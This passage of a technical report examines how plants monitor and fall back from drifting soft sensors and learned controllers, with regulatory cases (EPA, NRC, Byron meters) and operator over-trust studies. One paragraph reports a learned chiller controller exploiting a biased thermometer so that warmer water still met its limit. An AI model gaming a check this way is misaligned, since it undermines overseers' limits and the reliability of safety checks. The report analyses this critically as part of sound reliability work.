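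These judgments are a starting point. A Kalman-type calculation revises the five numbers as delayed laboratory results and process signals arrive, and the software adds the resulting correction to the frozen soft sensor's estimate. Safety gates shrink the correction when the evidence is weak.

The main tests concern a tailings thickener 50 meters across at a plant in Nanjing, where a soft sensor estimates how concentrated the settled slurry is. The hardest scenarios were hidden shifts, such as a failure in chemical dosing, which barely show in the sensor's inputs. The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, for a soft sensor built on a small recurrent neural network:

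| Version | Average error under hidden shifts (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| Frozen soft sensor | 22.96 |
| Corrections from delayed laboratory results | 20.46 |
| Process and sensor evidence added | 18.47 |
| Language model's judgments added | 18.33 |
| Language model kept, both safety gates removed | 5.31 |

The full method reduced the error by 20 percent, and the language model contributed about 3 percent of that reduction. Most of the benefit came from laboratory results and process signals, which need no language model. Swapping in other language models changed the errors by at most 5 percent, which the researchers attribute to later evidence soon overriding the initial judgment. The language model helped more with faulty sensors, where it accounted for about a fifth of the improvement.

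Without the gates (last row), the error under hidden shifts fell by 77 percent, but under shifts visible in the inputs it rose from the frozen soft sensor's 0.67 to 0.73. The researchers kept the gates, which is the safer choice in a closed loop but gives up most of the possible correction in the cases where the soft sensor is least accurate.

Under the same hidden shifts, conventional retraining left the error almost unchanged, at 22.90 after refitting the whole network and 22.57 after refitting its last layer.

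### Forgetting on a quiet column

Kano and Ogawa describe how recursive updating can harm a model even when the samples are perfect. If the process stays within a narrow range for some time, the model adapts too closely to that range and no longer works outside it. Tight control keeps the process within such a range.

Suppose the controller has kept tray 5 of the invented column within a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees for a month. An engineer refits a simplified soft sensor, with tray 5 as its only input, to the month's 30 laboratory results, each of which scatters around the line by 0.2 points. The standard error of the fitted weight is

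0.2 / (0.2 × √30) = 0.18

The true weight is 0.20, so the uncertainty is nearly as large as the weight, and about one refit in seven would give it the wrong sign. In the original two years of data, the tray temperature varied by a full degree and there were some 700 results, so the standard error was below 0.01. The refit would therefore replace a good weight with a much less reliable one. Nobody would notice the error at the usual 64 degrees, because the constant adjusts to fit, but it would appear when the feed or the setpoint next changed.

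Mixing old samples with new ones, as Chen and colleagues did, protects against this. So does updating only the constant, not the weights, until the process has changed enough to justify a refit.

### Using the bias term as an alarm

A bias update that works well can hide a failing soft sensor. In the example of the drifting tray 5 thermometer, the true C5 content rose by 0.6 points over six weeks. If the software had applied 0.35 of each day's discrepancy to the bias term, the C5 would have stayed within about 0.04 points of its target, apart from noise, and the laboratory chart would have looked excellent. But the thermometer would still have been broken, and the bias term would have grown to almost 0.6 to compensate.

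The hidden fault becomes a problem when a technician repairs it by recalibrating the thermometer. The estimate jumps by 0.6 points, and the controller adds reflux until the true C5 is about 1.4 percent. The column then gives away butane until updates from laboratory results remove the old correction, which takes several days at 0.35 a day.

Plotting the accumulated bias is an easy way to catch degradation, because the software already stores it. When the soft sensor is working properly, the bias fluctuates around zero. If the sensor's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, noise alone gives the bias a standard deviation of about 0.09. An alarm set at 0.3 would therefore rarely go off falsely. In the thermometer example, it would go off after a little over three weeks, while the product was still on target. It would also detect the extra propane, which doesn't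 change any temperature on the column.

The shape of the bias plot suggests the cause. A jump on a single date points to a recalibration, a new feed or a change in the laboratory's method, while a slow climb is more typical of fouling or a drifting instrument. If the bias rises and falls with production rate, a weight is probably wrong or an input is missing, and further bias updates will only correct for past errors without fixing the cause.

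King recommends a second, slower check: counting how often the estimate is wrong within a set period and using the count to decide whether to re-engineer the model. Gao and colleagues propose a similar check for models that give a range with each prediction. They use conformal prediction, which sets the range from the model's errors on measured batches so that it should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. If ten or more of the last 50 results fall outside their ranges, the model is probably deteriorating, since an accurate one would miss that often only about 2.5 percent of the time. At Merck's rate of production, 50 batches take about three months. The ranges were also least reliable near the upper control limit, where an error matters most.

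Software that screens bias updates should save the ones it rejects. Küsel and colleagues check the range and rate of change of each new value before using it, which protects the loop from a contaminated sample. But a sudden change in the feed can also produce an implausible value, and if the software discards it, the estimate stays wrong and the evidence is lost. A rejected update is a good reason to draw a second sample the same day.

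## What do regulators demand of estimators they allow in place of measurements?

A refinery decides for itself how often to check a soft sensor, but a public body sets the terms when a plant wants to use an estimate in place of a legally required measurement. US air-pollution rules and nuclear licensing both set such terms, and European medicine regulators have drafted rules for AI models.

### Emission estimates in the United States

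A plant with a limit on a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides can measure its emissions with an analyzer in the stack or, with approval, calculate them from process readings with a soft sensor called a predictive emission monitoring system. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 16* (EPA, 2017) lists the tests such a system must pass before its estimates count as evidence of compliance. The rule took effect on April 24, 2009 (EPA, 2009).

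The owner must finish training the model before the tests begin. Testers then measure the gas in the stack at low, middle and high load and compare the results with the model's estimates. A system that only reports excess emissions needs at least nine test runs, three at each load. A system that demonstrates continual compliance needs at least 27, and it must also pass statistical tests for bias, scatter and correlation. The main score is

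relative accuracy = (average difference + confidence term) / average reference value

and it may not exceed 10 percent when emissions are above 100 parts per million, or 20 percent when they are between 10 and 100.

Suppose stack measurements average 150 parts per million over nine runs at middle load. The model's estimates average 5 lower, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6. With the statistical multiplier of 2.306 for nine runs, the confidence term is 2.306 × 6/√9 = 4.6. The relative accuracy is (5 + 4.6)/150 = 6.4 percent, so the model passes. But the model counts as biased because the average difference is larger than the confidence term, so the owner must multiply all later estimates by a correction factor of about 1.03.

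The owner also sets a minimum and maximum for every input. Estimates made from readings outside those ranges do not count, and the system must alert the operator when a reading leaves its range. The plant may burn only fuels that the tests or the training covered.

Checking each input against its own range is a weaker test than the Q statistic described earlier. If the invented column had approved ranges of 59 to 66 degrees for tray 5 and 72 to 79 for tray 10, readings of 60 and 78 would both pass, even though the pair is far from the usual pattern, with a Q of 12.5 against a limit of 0.66. EPA covers part of this gap by requiring a daily check of every input. The plant may compare duplicate sensors, take a spot reading at a known condition, or run a second model that checks the sensors against one another. Some checking systems also substitute a value when a sensor fails, but the owner may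 use such values only with the agency's approval.

After certification, the owner audits the estimates in three quarters of each year, each time comparing them with at least three half-hour measurements from a portable analyzer or the official test method. In the fourth quarter, the owner does a full test of at least nine runs. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for PS 16* (2016) confirm that the quarterly audit uses the same sliding tolerance as the yearly test. These minimums add up to less than eight hours of reference measurements a year. A system that passes a year of audits and the next yearly test may drop to one mid-year audit, but returns to quarterly audits if it fails.

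An estimate that goes wrong the day after an audit could therefore stay wrong for three months, or six on the reduced schedule, if the daily input check does not detect the error. Relationship drift is the most likely cause of such a miss.

The rule deals with known changes more directly. If the plant replaces an important sensor and the new one gives a different output, the owner must repeat the yearly test. That test would catch the recalibrated thermometer from the invented column. After a failed audit, a process modification, a new operating mode or turbine aging, the owner must fully recertify the estimator within 60 operating days or 180 calendar days, whichever is earlier. Because a turbine ages gradually, the owner has to decide when the change has become significant, and in practice a failed audit may be the first sign.

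The stack measurement is a good reference because it does not depend on the model. But the owner arranges the tests, and an estimate that reads low is convenient for the owner. The specification does not report how many audits failed, so it is evidence of what EPA requires but not of how much drift the tests catch.

### Cross-checking sensors in nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors measure each safety-related quantity with several redundant sensors. US plants have traditionally calibrated each sensor by hand once per fuel cycle, the period of perhaps 18 months between refuelings. Hines and Seibert's *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2006), written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, cites studies in which fewer than 5 percent of the manually calibrated instruments needed correction.

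On-line monitoring would replace most of that work. A model uses the other sensors to estimate what each sensor should read, and technicians calibrate only the sensors that disagree with their estimates. The estimate replaces the technician's reference instrument, while the sensor itself continues to feed the safety system.

Each sensor has two limits on its deviation from the estimate. Beyond the first, the plant schedules a calibration for the next refueling. Beyond the second, it must declare the sensor inoperable. If the sources of error are independent, the second limit is

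limit = √(drift² + test equipment² + calibration² − estimate² − single point²)

The first three terms are the errors that the plant's safety calculations already allow for. The fourth is the uncertainty of the model's estimate. The fifth compensates for checking the sensor at only one point of its range, since a reactor usually runs near full power.

If the allowances are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 percent and the single-point term is 0.25 percent, an estimate accurate to 0.5 percent gives a limit of 1.09 percent. An estimate accurate to 1.0 percent lowers the limit to 0.66 percent, and at about 1.2 percent the limit reaches zero, making the method unusable. A poor estimator costs the plant money because the plant has to calibrate sensors that are working properly. This is a better incentive than a pass mark, which gives the plant no reason to improve an estimator that already passes.

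#### One bad sensor, and several bad sensors

The method's first weakness is what nuclear engineers call spillover, in which a faulty input corrupts the estimates for the healthy sensors. Suppose four sensors measure the same pressure and the model takes their average. If one drifts 2 percent high, the average rises by 0.5 percent, so the faulty sensor appears only 1.5 percent high and the three good ones appear 0.5 percent low. With two sensors, each would appear 1 percent off, and nobody could tell which was wrong.

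A program from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reduces the problem by weighting each sensor according to how many others agree with it. If agreement means a difference of at most 1 percent, the sensor that is 2 percent high gets a weight of zero and the estimate returns to the true value. A sensor that is 0.9 percent high still counts fully, so a slowly drifting sensor distorts the estimate until its error exceeds the tolerance. Other models reduce each sensor's influence by using up to about 30 related sensors of different kinds, but they need error-free training data that cover the whole operating range.

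The second weakness is drift that all the redundant sensors share. Between March and October 1987, oil slowly leaked from the sealed modules of a group of pressure transmitters at the Millstone 3 reactor in Connecticut, and the whole group drifted in the same direction. The sensors still agreed with one another, so an averaging method would not have detected the drift. Hines and Seibert's review for the NRC calls this the only noted case of its kind. Models that also use other types of sensor can detect shared drift, because the group's readings no longer match those from the rest of the plant.

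#### The NRC's conditions

EPRI asked the NRC to let plants calibrate each safety-related sensor as rarely as once in eight years. The commission's staff objected that the estimates were less accurate than the usual reference instruments, could not be traced to a national standard, and did not test a sensor at the level where it would shut down the reactor. They also noted that technicians would have fewer chances to inspect the instruments. In 2000 they accepted the general idea, without endorsing any particular model, and attached 14 conditions. Several address problems described in earlier sections:

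- The plant must account for all the uncertainty in the estimate, in its acceptance limits or its safety calculations.
- The algorithm must distinguish a change in the process from a drifting instrument, or the plant must use administrative controls instead.
- Sensors that normally sit at the top or bottom of their range are excluded unless the plant can justify including them.
- Before first use and before each scheduled check, the plant must test the software with simulated signals of known, traceable accuracy.

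The approved procedure also requires technicians to calibrate at least one sensor from each redundant group by hand every fuel cycle, taking the sensors in turn. With four sensors and an 18-month cycle, each gets a manual calibration every six years. This guards against shared drift because calibrating a single sensor would reveal a fault like Millstone's. Such a fault could still last until the next refueling, as it could under the old schedule.

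Almost nobody used the approval because its conditions were so strict. In *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies*, Shumaker says that the industry found a few of them too restrictive and too expensive. Shumaker works for AMS, a company that sells the monitoring service. The NRC (2021) accepted a new proposal from AMS for pressure transmitters, and AMS has since reported license changes for six reactors.

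There is some evidence that the method finds faults. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, a monitoring system of this type detected a failed temperature sensor and failures of reactor coolant pump seals, although the plant used it to watch equipment, not to skip calibrations. The French utility EDF, with its regulator's approval, uses a form of averaging at all 54 of its nuclear units and has reported excellent results in detecting drift early. Neither account gives the number of faults the method missed.

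### The feedwater meters at Byron

The best-documented failure of a nuclear estimate involved a correction factor. Engineers calibrated it by taking the ratio of one meter's reading to another's, not by fitting a model to past data, but it had the same effect on the plant as a biased soft sensor would.

A reactor's license limits its heat output, which the plant calculates largely from the flow of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. The usual meter is a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe in which the drop in pressure indicates the flow. Deposits can distort its reading so that the plant runs below its licensed power. To recover the lost output, Exelon fitted its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois with ultrasonic meters that do not obstruct the flow. Two sets of transducers send signals across the pipe, and swirls in the water leave a pattern on each signal. Software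 calculates the water's speed from the time the pattern takes to travel from the first set to the second. The plants corrected later venturi readings by multiplying them by the ratio of ultrasonic flow to venturi flow.

At Byron the ultrasonic meters read low, so the calculated power was also too low, and the plant raised the reactors' power until the calculation matched the limit. According to Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004), the worst cases were 2.62 percent above the limit on Unit 1 and 1.88 percent on Unit 2. Unit 1's limit was 3,586.6 megawatts of heat, so its excess was about 94 megawatts. The excess may have begun when the plant started using the meters in May 2000, more than three years before Exelon withdrew them.

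#### Four years of reviews

Engineers had suspected a problem from the start. Exelon's *Byron Thermal Power Measurement* (2003) records that the first tests, in 1999, used identical techniques at both plants but gave a correction of about 2 percent at Byron and 1 percent at Braidwood. After both plants received permission to raise their power by 5 percent, only Braidwood reached the expected level. Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003) lists what the company did about the differences.

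| Date | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 to May 2000 | Second ultrasonic instrument, review by the vendor, internal design review | Meters within the vendor's criteria |
| February 2002 | Independent review inside Exelon | Anomalies in fuel use; Byron removed the correction, then restored it when fuel specialists found the figures within the predicted range |
| March 2002 | Review by the vendor, head office and plant, including a comparison of the shared pipe with the individual lines | Meters working as designed |
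| October 2002 | Formal evaluation of the cause | Cause indeterminate; plant judged to be within its limit |
| August 2003 | Meter on the shared pipe against the sum of the four lines on Unit 1 | Difference of 1.572 percent, against 0.70 allowed |
| By March 2004 | Radioactive tracer in the feedwater | Meter on the shared pipe also biased; venturis accurate |

The person who did the October 2002 evaluation disagreed with its conclusion, and the plant acknowledged the dissent but kept the correction. Most of the early reviews were checks of whether staff had followed the vendor's procedures when installing the meter, which they had. Fuel use was a more independent check, since a reactor running above its limit consumes fuel faster. But the uncertainty in that check was too large to rule out an error of one or two percent, so a result within the expected range should not have settled the question.

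The NRC learned of the doubts in late 2002. In January 2003 it wrote to Exelon that plant performance data suggested Unit 1 might be above its thermal power limit, according to Exelon's *Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (2003). Exelon replied that the reactor was within its limit, then in March began a broader test plan, which led to the failed comparison in August. The plant cut electrical output by 32 megawatts at Unit 1 and 22 megawatts at Unit 2, and went back to uncorrected venturi readings.

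Even then, the company underestimated the error. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003) contains the first notices, which put the excess at about 1.5 percent on Unit 1 and 0.6 percent on Unit 2. The Unit 1 figure relied on the ultrasonic meter on the shared pipe, which the tracer test later showed was biased in the same direction. As at Millstone, the problem was that two instruments of the same type can share an error. The tracer worked on a different principle and showed that the original venturis had been right.

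Exelon's investigators first blamed noise from pressure pulses in the pipes, but after the tracer test they called that explanation incomplete. They also cited a lack of questioning attitude and the failure to use a diagnostic tool that could have found the noise. New safety analyses, which assumed the worst-case power plus 2 percent, met all acceptance criteria.

#### What the NRC had approved

The NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004) lists 30 US reactors that used this make of meter. Seventeen, including the Exelon reactors, used it to recover lost power, and the commission had not specifically reviewed the meters' installation or use for that purpose. The other 13 used it to raise their licensed limit. US rules normally require plants to analyze accidents at 1.02 times their licensed power, to allow for measurement error. A plant that can show an uncertainty of only 0.5 percent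 may reduce that margin and run at 1.5 percent higher power. If the meter is then wrong, less margin remains to absorb the error.

Fort Calhoun in Nebraska avoided this. It obtained approval for a higher power limit in January 2004, then learned from Westinghouse, which sold the meter, that the meter might be inaccurate. The plant returned to the old limit in May without having used the new one, Nuclear Engineering International reports. By June 2007 the meter had led six plants to exceed their power limits, according to the NRC's *SRXB Hot Topics* (2007).

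In September of that year the NRC (2007) suspended its approval of the meter for new uses. The staff had concluded that a laboratory calibration did not necessarily hold in a plant's own pipes. They also criticized the lack of periodic in-plant calibration against an instrument traceable to a national standard. They did not require existing users to reply, because the effect on safety was small, but expected them to check their own meters. A competing ultrasonic meter passed the same re-evaluation, so the staff objected to this method and not to ultrasonic measurement in general.

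### Models in medicine factories

Medicine makers can use real-time release, judging a batch from process measurements and models instead of waiting for tests on the finished product. The European Commission's draft Annex 22, published for comment in July 2025 as an addition to the EU's manufacturing rules, covers AI models that could affect patient safety or product quality. It would allow only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. This would exclude self-updating estimators such as recursive PLS and keep large language models out of critical decisions.

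The draft would require the manufacturer to test the model on data kept separate from the training data and show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces. In service, the manufacturer would have to regularly monitor the model's performance and whether its inputs still resemble the test data. A fixed model is easier to validate but cannot correct its own drift. The draft does not specify how often someone must take a reference measurement, and an adopted version may differ.

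### Independence, frequency and tolerance

| Setting | Reference | Interval | Who must act | Evidence that the check caught drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack emissions | Direct measurement in the stack | Daily for inputs, quarterly or half-yearly for the estimate | Owner recertifies after a failure | Requirement only |
| Nuclear sensors | Other sensors, plus one manual calibration per group | Continuous or periodic monitoring; manual calibration every fuel cycle | Plant calibrates the sensor or declares it inoperable | Faults found at Palo Verde and, by EDF's account, in France |
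| Byron's correction factor | No traceable calibration in the plant | None fixed | Plant reduces power and notifies the NRC within 24 hours | Error found by tests outside the routine |
| Medicines (draft) | Independent test data | "Regularly" | Manufacturer | Requirement only |

In every setting, the company that benefits from the estimate also checks it. The regulator mainly influences what counts as a reference for that check. At Byron, one tracer test found more than years of reviews against the vendor's own criteria.

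A quarterly audit like EPA's would not have caught Byron's errors, however, because its tolerance is 10 percent at higher concentrations and Byron's worst error was 2.62 percent. That tolerance suits a stack whose emissions are well below the limit, but a reactor runs right at its limit, where an error of a percent or two is already a violation.

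## What should the plant do when an estimate can no longer be trusted?

The plant needs a fallback to use in place of the estimate, and engineers have to design it before the estimate fails. A fallback can be as mild as ignoring one bad number or as drastic as shutting the unit down. The mild responses are easy to implement and stop obvious faults, but they miss a slowly growing bias.

### From a rejected value to a shutdown

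| Response | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the estimate's value and rate of change | Broken instruments, spikes | Slow bias, and any wrong value that looks normal |
| Holding the last good value | Gaps of a few minutes | An error already present in the held value |
| Validity flag | Any fault that a check has found | Faults that no check finds |
| Simpler controller on a measured temperature | Wrong weights, bad bias updates, faults in the other inputs | A fault in that thermometer, or a change in the feed |
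| Separate safety system | Dangerous pressures, temperatures and levels | Product that is off specification but not dangerous |

On the invented column, the software might accept only estimates between 0.5 and 4 percent C5 that change by at most 0.1 points a minute. If the tray 5 thermometer breaks and reads zero, the estimate drops to about −11 percent and the software rejects it. Rejecting the value is safer than clipping it to 0.5 percent. The clipped value would stay below the setpoint of 2.0 whatever the true C5 content, so integral action would keep cutting the reflux until it reached its minimum.

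The slow drift of the tray 5 thermometer never trips these limits. With no controller attached, it would lower the estimate by only about 0.00001 points a minute, a ten-thousandth of the rate limit. Narrower limits would reject more good estimates during ordinary disturbances and would still accept the steady 2.0.

Once the software has rejected a value, it needs a substitute, and the simplest is the last good one. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) filled short gaps in sensor readings this way in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. This fails over longer gaps because the controller keeps reacting to a number that no longer changes. Suppose the held C5 estimate is 2.1, the setpoint is 2.0, and the controller adds 0.5 t/h of reflux every hour. After eight hours it has added 4 t/h and the true C5 has fallen to 1.7, but the estimate is still 2.1. For gaps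 longer than a few minutes, it is better to freeze the valve than the estimate, although a frozen valve can't correct disturbances either.

A validity flag is a status that the estimator sends with each number, and everything that uses the estimate has to read it. If only the controller does, the high alarm and the optimizer will keep using an estimate that the controller has already dropped. The flag should also expire unless the estimator keeps renewing it, because a crashed program would otherwise leave its last "valid" in place. The helicopter operator's ground computer had a similar problem when it failed to process the data and showed no alerts. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) includes constant communication between the cloud software and the local equipment among eight safeguards for the learned controller that cools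 Google's data centers.

When the flag stays invalid, the plant can switch to a controller that holds a tray temperature and ignores the model. If the tray 5 thermometer reads 3 degrees low and the fallback holds tray 5 at an indicated 64 degrees, the true C5 settles at about 2.7 percent, slightly worse than the 2.6 percent reached with the soft sensor. Holding tray 10 at 77 degrees would avoid this error. Neither choice would help if the feed contained extra propane.

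The switch should also be smooth, so that the reflux does not jump. Usually the temperature controller starts with the current temperature as its setpoint, but this preserves any error the column already has. For example, if a bad laboratory result has moved the true C5 to 2.6 percent, a smooth switch would hold it there. The controller must therefore move its setpoint gradually to a cautious value, such as 60 degrees on tray 5, which in normal running corresponds to about 1.0 percent C5.

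A separate safety system has its own sensors and valves and never uses the estimate, so an error in the estimate cannot disable it as long as it shares no instruments with the estimator. On the column, it might cut off the heat when a dedicated pressure sensor reads too high. It does not protect product quality, since LPG with 2.6 percent C5 does not endanger the column.

### What falling back costs

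Suppose a customer accepts LPG with up to 2.5 percent C5 and the refinery keeps a margin of three standard deviations of the estimate's error. Then

setpoint = 2.5 − 3 × (standard deviation of the error)

With a soft sensor whose error is 0.3 points, the setpoint can be 1.6 percent. The temperature controller holds the composition less accurately, with an error of 0.5 points, so the setpoint can be only 1.0 percent. The lower setpoint requires about 6 t/h of extra reflux, on a flow of about 44 t/h, and leaves more butane in the gasoline.

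The setpoint has to change along with the controller. If the refinery switched to the temperature controller but kept aiming for 1.6, the limit would be only 1.8 standard deviations away. The C5 would then exceed the limit about 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent when the margin is three standard deviations.

The formula also shows when it is worth falling back on the temperature controller, which allows a setpoint of 1.0. If the soft sensor's error grows from 0.3 to 0.4, the refinery can keep using it at a setpoint of 1.3. The temperature controller is better only if the error exceeds 0.5. Any suspected bias must also be subtracted from the setpoint, so the soft sensor has no advantage if engineers suspect that it reads low by 0.6 points or more. Widening the margin is often the best response to mild doubt, and it needs no new equipment.

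Kano and Ogawa describe the same cost on Showa Denko's cracked-gasoline column. With only a daily laboratory analysis of the aromatics, the plant has to run far from its limits for safety, and engineers built the soft sensor to recover that margin. Falling back gives up the profit that justified the estimator, and the loss shows up immediately in the production figures. When Byron returned to uncorrected flow readings, one reactor lost 32 megawatts. No report shows the off-specification product that falling back prevented, so managers will tend to fall back too late.

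### Automatic fallback in two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, tested a learned controller with a built-in fallback on two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning, at a university campus and a mixed-use building. Every five minutes, for each of up to 100,000 combinations of equipment settings, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 measurements that had limits, such as water temperatures. The software discarded any combination likely to break a limit, with a margin of one standard deviation of the networks' predictions, so it was more cautious where the predictions were less certain.

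The building's ordinary rule-based controller was in charge by default. The learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch, and it lost control automatically in two situations:

- It had broken a limit by more than the tolerated amount.
- It had found no permissible settings, because of a software bug or because the limits contradicted one another.

Trane or the researchers could also switch off the learned controller whenever its recommendations worried them, and a person then had to switch it back on. Requiring a manual restart is a good rule, because a controller that restored itself could alternate with the fallback for days without anyone asking why. The reversions also helped the team find some faulty data, which it discovered only after noticing that the plant had reverted to the fallback.

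The learned controller and the fallback ran on alternate days for three months at each site, and the learned one used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Alternating days made the comparison fair, and everyone knew that the fallback worked because it ran every other day. A permanent installation would lose that benefit. Luo and colleagues do not say how often control reverted to the fallback.

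A biased sensor could also have kept this fallback from triggering. One chiller's own thermometer once read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the shared supply pipe, which the software used to check that the water was no warmer than 45°F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the pipe thermometer was right, but if the chiller's was right, the water was 2°F too warm and nothing would have triggered the fallback.

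Google's data centers had used an earlier version of the system, and savings there grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months. Gamble and Gao say they kept that controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The narrow range works like the wider margin on the column, except that it was in place from the start.

This evidence is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the chiller work as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. Learned controllers can also do worse than the rules they replace. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), one did markedly worse than the rule-based controller on security of supply during a three-day run on real equipment, although its developers had used a calibrated simulation. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a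 pre-deployment test that limits the chance of approving a bad learned controller and keeps a conventional one as the fallback, but such a test can't account for later changes in the plant.

### Handing over to a person

Many fallback plans rely on an operator to notice that something is wrong or to take over. Experiments on over-trust in automation suggest that neither is easy.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran by itself until one of nine faults occurred. An alarm then sounded, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Some students worked without help, and the others had one of three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second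 added a list of actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the student agreed. To check a diagnosis, students usually had to open two to four readings, each with a mouse click. They also had other tasks, such as writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute.

The aids improved performance and reduced workload. But students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control when it failed, and students relied too heavily on the diagnoses with all three aids. Leaving some of the work to people may therefore preserve their skills without making them check the diagnoses more.

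In earlier experiments with the same kind of simulation, between 21 and 75 percent of participants, depending on the study, followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the mistake. The tendency was stronger in people who had never seen the aid fail.

Training operators with failures helps, but only with the kind of failure they practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and told the others only that failures could happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched more carefully for faults that triggered no alarm, but were just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. A refinery that wants its operators to question plausible estimates would have to train them with plausible wrong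 ones, because practice with broken thermometers probably wouldn't carry over.

Results differ on whether more automation makes people check less. Manzey and colleagues cite a study in which the group with the most automated aid spent more time checking it and coped better when it failed. They find this result hard to interpret because the groups worked under different time pressure and practice had strong effects.

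The effect also depends on how busy people are, and control-room operators always have other tasks. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when watching the system was their only task. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that over-trust appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or instructions do not cure it.

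The students also had an easier job than a refinery operator would. An alarm alerted them to the problem, and they could find the evidence in a few clicks. On the invented column, no alarm sounds, and the best evidence is one laboratory result a day. During the thermometer drift, the reflux falls by only about 0.05 t/h per eight-hour shift, so no operator sees a change during a single shift.

An operator who has not followed the C5 content for months is also poorly prepared to take over. Running the column by hand requires knowing roughly what reflux suits the current feed and how long the trays take to settle after a change. Operators learn this by making the adjustments, which the controller has been doing instead. One remedy is to run the column on the temperature controller for a day each month and let operators set its target. This uses extra reflux that day, but it tests both the fallback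 and the operators.

### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how hard it can be for operators to take over when the whole plant is in trouble. No learned estimator was involved. An electrical storm disturbed several units, and lightning started a fire that shut down the crude unit. Operators kept one large unit, a catalytic cracker, running. An accident summary from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, reports that a valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open.

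Pumps kept filling the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas to be burned. The flare system was not built for that much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, ignited about 110 meters away and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began. Kano and Ogawa, citing the HSE investigation, report 26 injured and about £48 million of damage.

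The investigators found too many alarms, poorly prioritized, and displays that gave no overview of the process. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The false valve position resembles a wrong estimate, because the screen showed a normal value that operators had no particular reason to doubt. An overview comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out might have exposed the error. The relief system, which didn't rely on anyone reading a screen correctly, opened, but its designers had not allowed for this much liquid.

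Kano and Ogawa point out that modern control systems make alarms cheap and easy to install, so critical alarms get lost among unnecessary ones. Monitoring estimators can add to the problem. Suppose a refinery has 20 soft sensors, each with an alarm for its range, its T², its Q and its switch to fallback. A storm that disturbs every unit could set off all 80 alarms within minutes, when operators need to find the one about a full vessel. A better design would switch each controller automatically and send one message per column, stating which controller is now active and what the operator should do, if anything.

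### The joint guidance of December 2025

On December 3, 2025, nine government agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that run physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists model drift among the risks and gives changes to the production process as a cause. Several of its recommendations concern fallback:

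- List every AI component, and every other component that relies on one.
- Log the inputs and outputs of these components.
- Set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control, such as when the AI's performance falls too low.
- Include AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, in the plant's safety and emergency procedures.

The inventory may be the most useful item. For the column, it would show that the C5 estimate goes to the reflux controller, the high alarm and perhaps an optimizer, so that a fallback can cover all of them. The log would let engineers work out afterward which decisions a bad estimate had affected.

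CISA and the other agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved in the decisions. The over-trust experiments suggest that human involvement protects less than it seems to, since a person who approves a recommendation without checking it adds little. The agencies partly recognize this problem, warning that operators may lose their manual skills and suggesting that staff be trained to verify AI outputs with other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses.

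The guidance is voluntary, and it reports no trials of whether plants that follow it catch more failures. It is aimed at machine learning and large language models, though the agencies say it may also apply to traditional statistical models. Most of the soft sensors in the 2009 Japanese survey were ordinary linear regressions. A plant could easily leave these out of an AI inventory, even though it uses their estimates to move valves.

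It also gives no figures for the thresholds, which each plant has to choose. For the column, the margin calculation suggests reverting when the standard deviation of the soft sensor's error exceeds 0.5 points. But with one laboratory result a day, it takes a month to estimate that standard deviation to within about 13 percent.

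## Which of these practices carry over to AI components that feed other software?

Many programs now send data through an AI component and act on the result without a person reading it. The component may be a language model that sorts messages, scores applications or copies figures out of documents. It may also be an agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a code editor, and another agent may build on its work. Checking a sample of outputs against an independent reference still works well when the outputs have right answers. Controlling updates is harder to carry over because the supplier can change the model without telling its customers.

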